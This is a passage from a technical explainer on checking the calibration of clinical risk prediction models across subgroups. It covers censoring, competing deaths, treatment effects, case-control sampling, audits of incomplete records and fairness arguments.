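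| What the analyst does with the 465 leavers | Observed events | Predicted events | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as non-events | 105 | 100 | 1.05 |
| Drops them | 105 | 53.5 | 1.96 |
| Uses a Kaplan–Meier estimate | 140 | 100 | 1.40 |

Dropping the leavers makes the event rate too high because it removes only people who had no event while in the study. The Kaplan–Meier method keeps them for as long as they were under observation. At each time *j* when events occur, it divides the number of events d_j by the number of people still under observation n_j, and multiplies the chances of getting through each time without an event:

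S = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) …

Treating each five-year period as one step gives 0.930 × 0.925 = 0.86. The ten-year risk is therefore 14%, or 140 events among 1,000 people.

This assumes that the leavers had the same later risk as those who stayed. If their risk was twice as high, 70 of them had the event after leaving, and the true O/E is 1.75.

When people in one group drop out earlier than those in another, counting them as non-events makes that group's O/E too low. For example, two groups with the same risks could have ratios of 1.05 and 1.40 if people dropped out of only the first. Calculating a Kaplan–Meier estimate for each group removes this difference if dropping out is unrelated to risk within each group.

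If leaving depends on recorded characteristics such as age, analysts can weight each observed event by 1/G, where G is the probability that a similar person was still under observation at that time. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) gives the formula. In the example, G is 1 for the 70 early events and 0.5 for the 35 later ones, so the weighted total is again 140.

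Another approach is to shorten each prediction to match the person's follow-up. *iCARE*, a software package for risk models, calculates risk up to a person's last contact with the study. Stopping the calculation at the event is an error. *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation* illustrates this with a forecast of how many babies will die within 200 years. All of them will, but if the analyst counts each baby's risk only up to their age at death, a correct model will predict deaths for only half of them on average, giving an O/E of 2.

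Deaths from other causes need different treatment from withdrawals, because someone who has died can no longer have a fall. Suppose that among 1,000 older people, 100 have a serious fall in the first five years and 400 others die. Of the 500 who remain, 50 fall in the next five years, so 15% of the original group fall over the ten years. A Kaplan–Meier estimate that treats deaths as censoring gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, so a model that correctly predicted 15% would have an O/E of 1.27 instead of 1. The error is largest in groups with high death rates.

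The cumulative incidence avoids this problem by multiplying the rate in each period by the share of people still alive and event-free at its start and adding the results, which gives 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. The Aalen–Johansen method does this calculation when some people also leave early.

### Pseudo-values and a model of serious falls

A calibration plot needs an outcome for each person, whereas these methods give one figure for a whole group. Pseudo-values solve this problem. With *n* people in the data, person *i*'s pseudo-value is

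n × F − (n − 1) × F₋ᵢ,

where F is the estimated risk from everyone's data and F₋ᵢ is the estimate without person *i*. If nobody leaves early, the pseudo-value is exactly 1 for people with the event and 0 for people without it. In the example with 465 leavers, the values are as follows.

| What happened | People | Pseudo-value |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the first five years | 70 | 1.00 |
| Left after five years | 465 | 0.08 |
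| Event in the next five years | 35 | 1.93 |
| No event in ten years | 430 | −0.08 |

A pseudo-value of 1.93 is meaningless as one person's outcome, but before rounding the pseudo-values add up to the correct total of 140 events. If a group has a higher later risk and its members also leave follow-up earlier, pseudo-values calculated from everyone's data will be too low for the members who leave. A subgroup check should therefore calculate pseudo-values within the group.

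Archer, Koshiaris and colleagues (2022), in *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls*, used pseudo-values to check ten-year predictions of falls leading to hospital admission or death. The model is for people in England aged 40 or over whose blood pressure might need treatment. The validation data covered 3.8 million patients with a median follow-up of 6.7 years. Of these patients, 5.4% had a serious fall and 8.8% died first. Archer and colleagues calculated the pseudo-values from Aalen–Johansen estimates, so the results account for competing deaths and for patients whose follow-up ended early.

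The original model had a ten-year O/E of 1.68. In the development data, its predictions were too low for low-risk patients and much too high for high-risk ones, so the team recalibrated it on those data. In the validation data, the recalibrated model had an O/E of 1.84 (95% interval 1.81 to 1.87). Recalibration made the calibration curve less extreme but increased the average error.

The miscalibration surprised Archer and colleagues because the two sets of patients were similar. They suggest that the databases may define or record falls differently. Pseudo-values can't correct for such differences, because they account only for people who leave and not for unrecorded falls.

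The model under-predicted for every subgroup except "other ethnicity", where O/E was considerably lower. That category included 22% of the validation patients but only 0.9% of the development patients, and 0.4% of the patients in it had a recorded fall, compared with 9.5% of white patients. The category probably means something different in the two databases, so its lower ratio is weak evidence that the model treats these patients differently.

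### Treatment that prevents the event

Treatment can make a correct prediction look too high. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk without treatment for everyone in a group, and half of them get a drug that halves their risk. The event rate is then 22.5% and O/E is 0.75. Treatment can also hide under-prediction. If the untreated risk is really 40% but the model still predicts 30%, treating half the group with the same drug lowers the event rate to 30%, and O/E is 1.00 instead of 1.33.

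Whether this is an error depends on what the model is meant to predict. Archer and colleagues intend their falls model to predict the risk under current care, so outcomes under current care are the right comparison. A model that helps doctors decide whom to treat may instead need to predict the risk without treatment.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, measure calibration against the outcome under a chosen reference treatment, which can be no treatment. If Y⁰ is that outcome and Z stands for a person's characteristics, the error for people with characteristics *z* is

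δ⁰(z) = E(Y⁰ − p | Z = z),

and a positive value means under-prediction. Nobody observes Y⁰ for people who got the other treatment, so the framework estimates it. One regression predicts the outcome under the reference treatment, m(Z), and another predicts the probability of getting the other treatment, e(Z). With D equal to 1 for people who got the other treatment, the usual way to combine them is

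m(Z) + [(1 − D)/(1 − e(Z))] × (Y − m(Z)).

Each person's estimated outcome is the regression's prediction, plus a weighted correction based on their actual outcome if they were on the reference treatment. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because, in large samples, its average is right if either the outcome regression or the regression used for the weights is right. The sum of the estimates can replace the number of events in O/E.

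The estimate also requires that people with any given characteristics could have received either treatment, and that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. The second requirement often fails when doctors use their judgement to choose treatments, so Neher and Wolfson consider the method most convincing in randomised trials.

One simpler method is to drop treated people, but *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that this works only if treatment is unrelated to other predictors of the outcome. Otherwise, the analyst can weight each untreated person by 1/(1 − e(Z)), where e(Z) is the probability of treatment given covariates Z. In a simulated example with a perfect model, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found a weighted event rate of 41.8%, compared with an average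 prediction of 41.3%.

Neher and Wolfson use their estimates to search for poorly predicted groups with an "unfairness tree", which repeatedly splits the population on the characteristic most strongly linked to the error. The test at each split compares each subgroup's share of estimated events with its share of predicted events, so it does not detect when a model under-predicts everyone's risk by the same factor.

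They applied the tree to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from the GUSTO-I trial. The trial randomly assigned patients to one of two clot-dissolving drugs, streptokinase or tPA, and the reference was streptokinase rather than no treatment. All six models had generally good overall calibration, but one of the most detailed under-predicted deaths among 5,013 patients outside the United States who had long delays before treatment and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It also over-predicted deaths among 5,993 lower-risk American patients.

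Randomisation makes the causal assumptions plausible here, but the two simplest models did not use the drug as a predictor. They predict an average risk across both drugs, so comparing their predictions with deaths under streptokinase alone introduces a small error if one drug works better.

Sometimes too few comparable patients have an observed outcome for any of these methods to work. After a cardiac arrest, for example, whether doctors can observe a patient's potential for recovery depends on treatment decisions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to the patients whose outcomes are missing, and evaluates models separately on those patients.

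### Sampling by outcome

Case-control studies choose people because of their outcomes. Researchers might include everyone with a cancer but only one in nine people without it. This multiplies the odds of cancer in the sample by *k*, the sampling rate for cases divided by the rate for controls, so

logit P(Y = 1 | p, sampled) = logit P(Y = 1 | p) + log k.

Suppose the model predicts 10% for everyone in two groups, whose true rates are 10% and 14%.

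| Group | True O/E | O/E in the sample | True calibration intercept | Intercept in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Second | 1.40 | 5.94 | 0.38 | 2.58 |

The sample's O/Es and intercepts don't show how accurate the model is for either group. The difference between the intercepts is still 0.38, so the groups can still be compared on the odds scale, but the ratio of the two O/Es falls from 1.40 to 1.19. The calibration slope doesn't change if the true relationship is a straight line on the logit scale. Under-recording distorts the slope because it counts some cases as non-cases, whereas case-control sampling only leaves people out.

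Even the relative comparison fails if sampling also depends on the group. Pfohl and colleagues worked out how training on selected data affects the best possible model that uses group membership when it is applied to everyone.

| Selection depends on | Same event rate at the same score in every group? | Calibrated in every group? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors, group or both | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only | Yes | No |
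| Outcome and group | No | No |
| Outcome and predictors | No | No |

In one of their simulations, the training data included 80% of the people without the event in each group, but 50% of the people with the event in one group and 25% in the other. A person with a score of 10% would then have a true risk of 15% in the first group and 26% in the second. The simulated calibration curves matched the theory.

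Researchers can recover absolute calibration if they know the sampling rates, as they do when they draw cases and controls from a cohort they are already following. Weighting each person by the inverse of their sampling probability, as in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* (2026), restores the original proportions. In the example, each control counts as nine people, and the O/Es return to 1.00 and 1.40.

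*Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* (Scott, Terry and Gu, 2026) compares models with and without race and ethnicity, using data from All of Us, a large US research programme. The researchers matched 11,617 women with breast cancer to 34,810 without it by age and length of follow-up, so a quarter of the sample had cancer by design. Their regression estimates the probability that each woman in a matched set is the case. These probabilities add up to one in each set, so the overall O/E is 1 however wrong the model is about absolute risk. Scott and colleagues therefore describe their calibration results as relative.

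They divided women into tenths by predicted probability and averaged the absolute value of log(O/E) across the tenths. Among women diagnosed two to five years before they joined, and their controls, the model with race and ethnicity but no neighbourhood data scored 0.98 for Black women and 0.27 for white women. For diagnoses made after joining, it scored 0.16 for both groups. Like other absolute measures, these scores don't show which group's risk the model under-predicts, and they tend to be higher for small groups.

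The test data for the two-to-five-year comparison contained only about 44 Black women with cancer, or about four per tenth. By chance alone, a correct model would score about 0.35 for Black women and about 0.15 for white women.

The study also has silent negatives. Only 58% of the 6,964 women who reported a history of breast cancer in a survey had a matching diagnosis in the programme's health records, which don't include care outside participating hospitals and clinics. If the records are less complete for one racial group, even the relative comparison may be wrong.

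## Recovering the true ratio with extra information

In the worked population, the minority group has 100 recorded events, as many as the model predicted. Another 40 people in the group had the event, but an analyst cannot detect this from the records alone and needs other information. The most direct approach is to check what happened to some of the people with no recorded event. Published event rates, known error rates or a second set of records can replace this check, but they require stronger assumptions.

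### Auditing recorded negatives

The minority group has 900 people with no recorded event. Suppose an auditor checks the true outcomes of 225 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 10 had the event. Each audited person represents 900/225 = 4 people, so the records miss about 40 events. Adding these to the 100 recorded events gives an estimated total of 140. With 100 events expected, the estimated O/E is 1.40.

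Let R be the number of recorded events, x the number of missed events the auditor finds, and w the number of people each audited person represents. If both counts vary roughly like Poisson counts, the logarithm of O/E has a standard error of about

√(R + w²x)/(R + wx) = √(100 + 16 × 10)/140 = 0.115.

The 95% interval for O/E is therefore 1.12 to 1.75, which excludes 1. The table shows the interval for audits of other sizes, assuming they find missed events at the same rate.

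| People audited | Missed events found | 95% interval for O/E |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 4 | 1.04 to 1.89 |
| 225 | 10 | 1.12 to 1.75 |
| 450 | 20 | 1.16 to 1.69 |
| 900 | 40 | 1.19 to 1.65 |

Even a complete audit leaves some uncertainty, because chance also affects how many people have the event. Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred checks.

Random audits work less well when events are rare. If the group had 10,000 people and the same 40 missed events, an audit of 225 would find only about one of them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this problem in records that a language model had labelled, with about 2,600 misses and 300 false positives. It recommends a stratified audit, which checks a larger share of the records in some categories than in others. In a calibration study, the auditor could check half of the high-risk people with no recorded event and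 a fifth of the low-risk ones, then count each missed event as two in the high-risk group and five in the low-risk group. The paper also recommends that auditors not see the study's outcome, since knowing it changes how they classify a record. For the same reason, a calibration auditor shouldn't see the predicted risks.

*A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record data* (Liu, Bustamante and colleagues, 2021) advises researchers to decide before the audit what share of recorded negatives must be correct, and to choose the sample size accordingly. That share needs to be very high, because the true O/E in the minority group is 1.40 even though 95.6% of recorded negatives are correct. To rule out an O/E above 1.10, at least 98.9% of recorded negatives must be correct, and an auditor would have to check about 270 of them without finding a missed event.

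Auditors may also want to stop checking labels as soon as the answer is clear, but an ordinary 95% interval isn't reliable if they look at the results repeatedly and use them to decide when to stop. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method whose intervals stay valid whenever the auditor stops. The method prioritizes the labels that most affect the final result, and in the paper's experiments it typically needed fewer checks than other methods with the same guarantee.

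Sampling can't recover missed events if the auditor checks a source that also lacks them. One hospital's notes won't show a stroke that another hospital treated, so the auditor needs insurance claims, other hospitals' records or reports from patients. If the auditor finds only 80% of the missed events in the sample, the 10 events found imply 50 missed events in the group, and O/E is 1.50.

### Event rates from outside the data

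A disease registry or national survey may supply a group's event rate when nobody can audit individual records. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, tested three American diabetes models this way. They calculated predicted risks for 8,674 White and 1,313 Black adults without a diabetes diagnosis who took part in a national health survey between 1999 and 2010. Nobody followed these people up, so the researchers compared the average predictions with incidence rates from the US Diabetes Surveillance System.

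The Framingham model predicts the risk of diabetes over eight years, and the ARIC model predicts it over nine. The Prediabetes Risk Test gives a score instead, so the researchers compared the share of people it flagged with the share who developed diabetes within eight years. They report E/O, and the table shows the inverse, O/E.

| Model | O/E, White adults | O/E, Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham (1999–2000 survey) | 0.71 | 1.33 |
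| ARIC (all surveys) | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Prediabetes Risk Test (all surveys) | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The Framingham model predicted that 7% of White and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes, compared with surveillance figures of 5% and 8%. The Prediabetes Risk Test has very low observed-to-expected ratios partly because it also screens for prediabetes, and it flagged about half of the population. For all three tools, the ratio for Black adults is about 1.9 times the ratio for White adults. All three results rely on the same surveillance rates, so they don't confirm each other independently.

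Those rates probably leave out undiagnosed diabetes. Cronjé and colleagues warn that observed incidence may change because doctors detect more cases, and that unequal detection could exaggerate or hide a racial disparity. They are less concerned about unequal detection because national data on diagnosed and undiagnosed diabetes show no observable difference between the groups. If doctors miss the same share of cases in both groups, all the ratios in the table are too low, but the relative gap is correct. Unequal detection would explain the whole gap only if doctors found 1.9 times as large a share of cases among Black adults as in the other group.

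Age is a more serious problem for the Framingham result. The surveillance rates are age-adjusted, so they describe a population with a standard mix of ages. The Black adults in the survey were about five years younger on average than the White adults, and diabetes becomes more common with age. The adjusted rate probably overstates how many of these Black adults developed diabetes, so the 1.33 may be too high. Analysts who use external rates should match them to the group's own ages before dividing.

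An external rate gives only the total number of events. This is enough to calculate O/E and the calibration intercept, but the slope also depends on how events divide between low-risk and high-risk people. If the recorded events are a random sample of all events in the group, we can use them to estimate that division. Suppose a registry shows 140 events in the minority group, and the 100 recorded events include 40 among people with a predicted risk of 5% and 60 among those with a predicted risk of 30%. Dividing the 140 events in the same proportions gives 56 and 84, and a slope of 1.08.

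*Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Kiryo, Futami and Sugiyama, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate expected calibration error. Its estimates were about as accurate as those from fully labelled data. Futami and Ishida's subgroup method also relies on this idea.

### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes an earlier study has measured how often the records are wrong. The recorded rate is r = sm + f(1 − m), where *f* is again the false-positive rate, so the true rate is

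m = (r − f)/(s − f).

In the minority group, *r* is 10%, *s* is 0.714 and *f* is zero, so *m* is 14% and the O/E is 1.40. The O/E is sensitive to small errors in *f*. At the same recorded rate, it would be 1.28 if 1% of people without the event were falsely recorded as having had it, and 1.15 if 2% were.

A precise estimate of sensitivity is hard to get because it uses only people who had the event. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 patients contains about ten cases. If the records identify nine of them, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 60% to nearly 100%.

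This uncertainty carries over to O/E. With no false positives, the logarithm of the corrected ratio has a standard error of about

√[1/R + (1 − s)/(sn)],

where *n* is the number of true events in the study that measured *s*. The table shows the resulting intervals for the minority group.

| True events in the earlier study | Events its records contained | 95% interval for O/E |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 0.95 to 2.06 |
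| 35 | 25 | 1.05 to 1.87 |
| 140 | 100 | 1.12 to 1.75 |
| Sensitivity known exactly | – | 1.15 to 1.70 |

An analyst who treats an estimate from 14 events as exact would report an interval of 1.15 to 1.70 and conclude that the model under-predicts. An interval that accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate includes 1.

When several quantities are uncertain, simulation is easier than a formula. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses an audit of 418 patients to study how well diagnostic codes identify chronic hepatitis C. The researchers repeatedly drew plausible values for the accuracy of positive and negative records, calculated the true prevalence each time, and reported the resulting distribution.

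The intervals in the table also assume that the earlier study measured sensitivity in the same group. A sensitivity estimate from another hospital, or from a population made up mostly of the majority group, can be precise but wrong for the minority group.

### Comparing several imperfect records

Comparing two incomplete sources can show how many events each one misses. Suppose the hospital records contain 100 of the minority group's events, the general practice records contain 70, and 50 events appear in both. The hospital records therefore contain 50 of the 70 events in the general practice records, or 71.4%. If they also contain 71.4% of all the group's events, the total is 100/0.714 = 140.

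This calculation requires that neither source contains false positives and that an event's presence in one source doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. Severe events may be more likely to appear in both. If this raised the overlap from 50 events to 60, the estimated total would fall to 117. If the sources mostly covered different patients and only 35 events overlapped, the estimate would rise to 200.

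Real sources often cover different patients. In the British data behind *UK phenomics platform for developing and validating electronic health record phenotypes*, hospital records supplied 32,930 cases of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and general practice records supplied 11,068. Across the diseases studied, patients identified in hospital records were substantially older. Both sources can also miss the same people. For type 2 diabetes, no cases appeared only in hospital records, so the overlap calculation would imply that general practice records were complete, although neither source includes undiagnosed people.

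In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to allow for false positives as well. Their method uses two imperfect records in two groups that have different event rates but the same recording error rates. Hanada and Futami form the groups from people with low and high predicted risks.

| | Low predicted risk | High predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Event in hospital records | 9% | 30% |
| Event in general practice records | 10% | 25% |
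| Event in both | 4.05% | 15.9% |

If the two records were unrelated, they would agree on an event in 9% × 10% = 0.9% of the low-risk group and 7.5% of the high-risk group. The excess agreement, 3.15 and 8.4 percentage points, arises because both records respond to the same true events. If *m* is a group's true event rate, its excess agreement equals

(s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂) × m(1 − m),

where the subscripts identify the two records. The recorded rates also differ between the groups by (s₁ − f₁) and (s₂ − f₂) times the difference in true rates. With six observed percentages and six unknowns, the analyst can solve for everything. The true rates here are 10% and 40%. The hospital records have a sensitivity of 0.72 and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the general practice records have 0.55 and 5%.

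The minority and majority groups can't serve as the two groups if recording differs between them, and a fairness check needs to find out whether it does. Splitting the minority group by predicted risk avoids this problem, but the method then requires events to have the same chance of being recorded at low and high predicted risk. With three or more records, the analyst doesn't need to split the group, but errors in different records must still be independent.

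Hanada and Futami use the estimated error rates to correct each label. A recorded 1 becomes (1 − f)/(s − f), and a recorded 0 becomes −f/(s − f). The corrected values are meaningless for one person, but their average equals the true event rate. Averaging the gap between the corrected labels and the predictions in each band of predicted risk, then taking absolute values, gives a noise-corrected expected calibration error.

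They tested it in simulations with three annotators, whose error rates ranged from 6% to 18%. Estimating the error rates worked almost as well as knowing them. In one scenario, however, averaging the annotators' labels or taking a majority vote was about as accurate as the correction. Like other measures based on absolute errors, the measure is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, averaging 1.3 percentage points with 8,000 examples. For a subgroup check, dividing the sum of the corrected labels by the predicted total gives O/E, which also shows whether the model predicts too high or too low.

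### Estimating relative rates

With only one incomplete record, an analyst may still be able to estimate how much more common an event is in one group than in another. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, develop a method for conditions that doctors often miss. They make three assumptions:

- Nobody has a false diagnosis.
- Within each group, doctors are equally likely to diagnose every true case.
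- People with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group.

The probability that a person is diagnosed is then their risk of having the condition, given their symptoms, multiplied by the diagnosis rate for their group. Suppose 10% of people with mild symptoms and 40% of people with severe symptoms have the condition, and doctors diagnose 50% of cases in group A and 80% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
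|---|---|---|
| Share with severe symptoms | 50% | 25% |
| Diagnosed, mild symptoms | 5% | 8% |
| Diagnosed, severe symptoms | 20% | 32% |
| Diagnosed, whole group | 12.5% | 14% |
| True rate, whole group | 25% | 17.5% |

In both groups, a diagnosis is four times as likely with severe symptoms as with mild ones. If mild symptoms get a weight of 1 and severe symptoms a weight of 4, the average weight is 2.5 in group A and 1.75 in group B. The ratio of these averages is 1.43, which matches the ratio of the true rates, even though the condition looks less common in A from diagnoses alone. Weights of 10 and 40 would fit equally well, because the risks can't be separated from the diagnosis rates using only diagnoses. The method therefore recovers the ratio between the groups' rates but not either group's actual rate.

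Dividing this ratio by the ratio of the groups' average predicted risks gives relative under-prediction. If a model's average prediction is the same for both groups, O/E is 1.43 times as high in A as in B. The symptoms should be information that the model doesn't use as predictors, such as injuries at a later visit. Otherwise, the third assumption would rule out the difference that a fairness check looks for.

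The assumption that people with the same symptoms have the same risk in both groups can fail without making the result useless. If the group with the higher overall rate also has a higher risk at every level of symptoms, by a constant factor, the method underestimates the disparity, so its estimate is still a lower bound. The usual checks can't detect this failure, because the extra risk has the same effect on the observed data as a higher diagnosis rate among people who have the condition.

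Shanmugam and colleagues applied the method to 15.4 million emergency department visits by women across the United States and 293,297 at a Boston hospital. In the national data, they estimated that intimate partner violence was 2.44 times as common among women on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, as among other women. In the Boston data, the estimate was 2.65 times. The corrected estimates fell steadily as neighbourhood income rose, as earlier research would suggest, while the uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent pattern. The agreement with earlier research makes the correction plausible, but the researchers couldn't confirm its accuracy on these visits without true outcomes.

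### Break-even sensitivity

An analyst with no extra data can still report how complete the records must be for a conclusion to hold. If nobody has a false record of an event, the true O/E is O\*/E divided by *s*. A model therefore avoids under-predicting a group only if

s ≥ O\*/E.

| O\*/E | Minimum *s* for no under-prediction | Minimum *s* for an O/E of 1.25 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
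| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

To allow for chance, the analyst can use the upper end of the interval for O\*/E. With 400 recorded events and an O\*/E of 0.80, the upper end is 0.88, so the records must contain at least 88% of events.

Two reassuring ratios can have very different break-even values. If diagnoses are the only source of error in the diabetes comparison, the ARIC model over-predicts for White adults as long as doctors diagnose more than 43% of new cases, and for Black adults as long as they diagnose more than 82%. An O\*/E of 1.00 looks perfect but is less reassuring than either of these ratios, since a single missing event means that the model predicted too few events.

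Causal sensitivity analysis extends this calculation to several errors at once. Fawkes and colleagues start with a diagram of how the true outcome, the recorded outcome, the group and the model's decision affect one another. The analyst sets a limit on how severe each error could be, and an algorithm searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data and those limits. Suppose that in the minority group *s* is at least 0.8 and the false-positive rate is at most 1%. O/E then lies between 0.91 and 1.25, which rules out the severe under-prediction of the worked example but not milder under- or over-prediction.

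The same approach covers selective testing and policies that change outcomes, such as a lender charging some borrowers more interest, which makes them less likely to repay. Fawkes and colleagues checked datasets for mislabelled outcomes, selection and policies of this kind. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. The ranges are only as credible as the limits the analyst chooses, so a report should explain where those limits came from.

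### Recalibrating a group before knowing the cause

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that when O\*/E is not 1 for a group, researchers should find out why the predictions and outcomes disagree before adjusting the group's predictions to make it 1. They describe a model of cancer recurrence from one hospital that fits poorly at another because the second hospital's pathologists grade tumours differently. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's grading, recalibrating the model will make it worse, even at the second hospital.

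Their argument is stronger when records are incomplete. Suppose a model predicts 140 events in a group and the records show 100, so O\*/E is 0.71. An analyst who recalibrates to the records lowers the predicted total to 100.

| Reason for the low O\*/E | Events the model should predict | O/E before | O/E after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people had the event | 100 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| The records miss 40 events | 140 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
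| Treatment prevented 40 events, and the model predicts untreated risk | 140 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

Recalibration fixes the model in the first row and breaks a correct model in the other two.

Hanada and Futami's experiments show the same harm. They took models trained on four datasets, simulated annotators who made errors, and recalibrated the models in three ways. Recalibrating to the annotators' uncorrected average labels made true calibration worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while using corrected labels improved it in 11 of the 12. On the income data, the calibration error was 6.6 percentage points before recalibration, 9.2 after adjusting to the uncorrected labels in bands of predicted risk, and 0.8 after adjusting to the corrected ones. The simulated errors suited the correction, but recalibrating to uncorrected labels also did harm in a test where real people classified photographs as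 animals or vehicles. It cut the apparent error from 2.8 points to 0.5 but increased the error against the reference labels.

The reply is that patients can't wait for an explanation. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves describe a model that predicts a 2% risk of a heart attack for someone whose risk is 40%. Leaving such a model alone while researchers look for the cause would deny people useful treatment. Much of the methodological guidance they criticise therefore recommends updating a poorly calibrated model, often by changing only its intercept. Swaminathan and colleagues concede that finding the cause takes expertise and good data, which may not be available, and that even a partial explanation helps. They don't oppose recalibration once researchers have looked for the cause.

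The direction of the correction settles part of this dispute. If O\*/E is above 1 and the only recording errors are silent negatives, raising the group's predictions to match the records won't make them too high on average, because the true O/E afterwards is 1/s, which can't be below 1. Lowering predictions because O\*/E is below 1 carries the risk in the table, so an audit should come before that correction. If the records also contain false positives, raising predictions can make them too high, because false positives can push O\*/E above 1 even for a correct model, as in the farm injury example.

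## Does under-prediction in a subgroup make a model unfair?

Suppose a hospital offers a preventive drug to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, and the model under-predicts risk for the minority group. Some members of the group then miss a drug that their true risk would justify, which seems unfair. The argument for calling it unfair has three premises:

- The hospital applies one threshold to everyone's predicted risk to decide who gets something valuable.
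- Near that threshold, the group's true risk is higher than its predicted risk.
- The higher a person's true risk, the stronger their claim to what the hospital is giving out.

If all three are true, the hospital wrongly passes over some members of the group. But any of them can be false even when the group's O/E is well above 1.

### Thresholds and limited places

Staff who know that a model under-predicts risk in a subgroup can correct for it by lowering that group's treatment threshold. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that the best threshold for a miscalibrated model is the score at which the true event rate reaches the level that justifies treatment. If that level is 20%, and the minority group's calibration intercept is 0.44 and its slope is 1, the corresponding score is 13.9%. Using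 this score as the group's threshold would undo the harm without changing the model.

Some judges reportedly make a similar correction to scores from COMPAS, which ignores gender. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women in Broward County, Florida, with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Judges who know this can discount women's scores. In the worked example, however, the records show nothing wrong with the minority group's predictions, so nobody would know to lower its threshold.

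When a programme fills a fixed number of places from the highest score down, only under-prediction relative to other groups matters. For example, a programme might have 100 places for 100 minority patients with a true risk of 30% and 100 majority patients with a true risk of 25%.

| Minority score | Majority score | Minority O/E | Majority O/E | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.5% | 2.00 | 2.00 | Minority patients |
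| 24% | 25% | 1.25 | 1.00 | Majority patients |
| 31% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.71 | Majority patients |

The minority patients lose every place in the last row, although the model slightly over-predicts their risk.

### Errors far from the threshold

O/E averages errors over the whole group, but a decision changes only if the predicted and true risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The table uses the earlier minority group, in which 800 people have a predicted risk of 5% and 200 have a predicted risk of 30%. Each row has 140 observed events against 100 expected, so O/E is 1.40. The last three columns show how many people have a predicted risk below the threshold and a true risk above it.

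| True event rates | Passed over at an 8% threshold | At 20% | At 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 7.5% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 200 |

At a 20% threshold, the under-prediction changes nobody's treatment. An analyst can check whether under-prediction matters at a given threshold by comparing that threshold with the true event rate among group members who score just below it. This check needs more data than estimating O/E, because few people score close to any one threshold.

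Hoessly gives an example of a miscalibrated model that never does worse than treating everyone or treating no one. It predicts a risk of 80% for half of the patients and 20% for the other half, when their true risks are 90% and 10%. But this is a weak standard. At a treatment threshold of 85%, clinicians using the model would treat nobody, including the half of patients whose true risk is 90%.

### When risk is a poor guide to who should benefit

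People at higher risk don't always gain more from treatment. A drug that halves a 20% risk prevents ten events per 100 people, while one that cuts a 30% risk by a tenth prevents three. If a treatment works less well in one group, its members may gain less from it than lower-risk people in other groups. The model may also predict the wrong outcome, such as healthcare costs instead of illness.

The harm reverses when a high score brings a penalty. If courts use a score to decide whom to detain, over-prediction harms the people being scored, as it does women scored by COMPAS. With under-prediction, some members of a group avoid detention while others with the same true risk are detained. Under-prediction may still harm people close to them, because most victims of violent crime know the offender, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out.

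The same kind of score can be used to help people or to penalise them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that US federal courts use the PCRA, a reoffending score, to direct efforts to reduce risk, so a high score there may bring help. *KAISEN* recommends choosing a fairness measure only after working out who reads the score, what action it triggers and what harm each kind of error causes.

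### When an error is also unfair

Even when all three premises hold, people can be wrongly passed over without being treated unfairly, because a charge of discrimination requires a comparison between groups. If the model under-predicts risk equally in both groups and the threshold is fixed, people in both groups miss treatment they should have had. The model is bad, but neither group can claim it was treated worse than the other.

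Loi and Heitz (2022) build this comparison into their test in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* They use the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, under which discrimination means treating someone worse than another person because they belong to a socially salient group. The definition also requires that such treatment either generally leaves the group worse off or comes from hostility or a belief in the group's inferiority.

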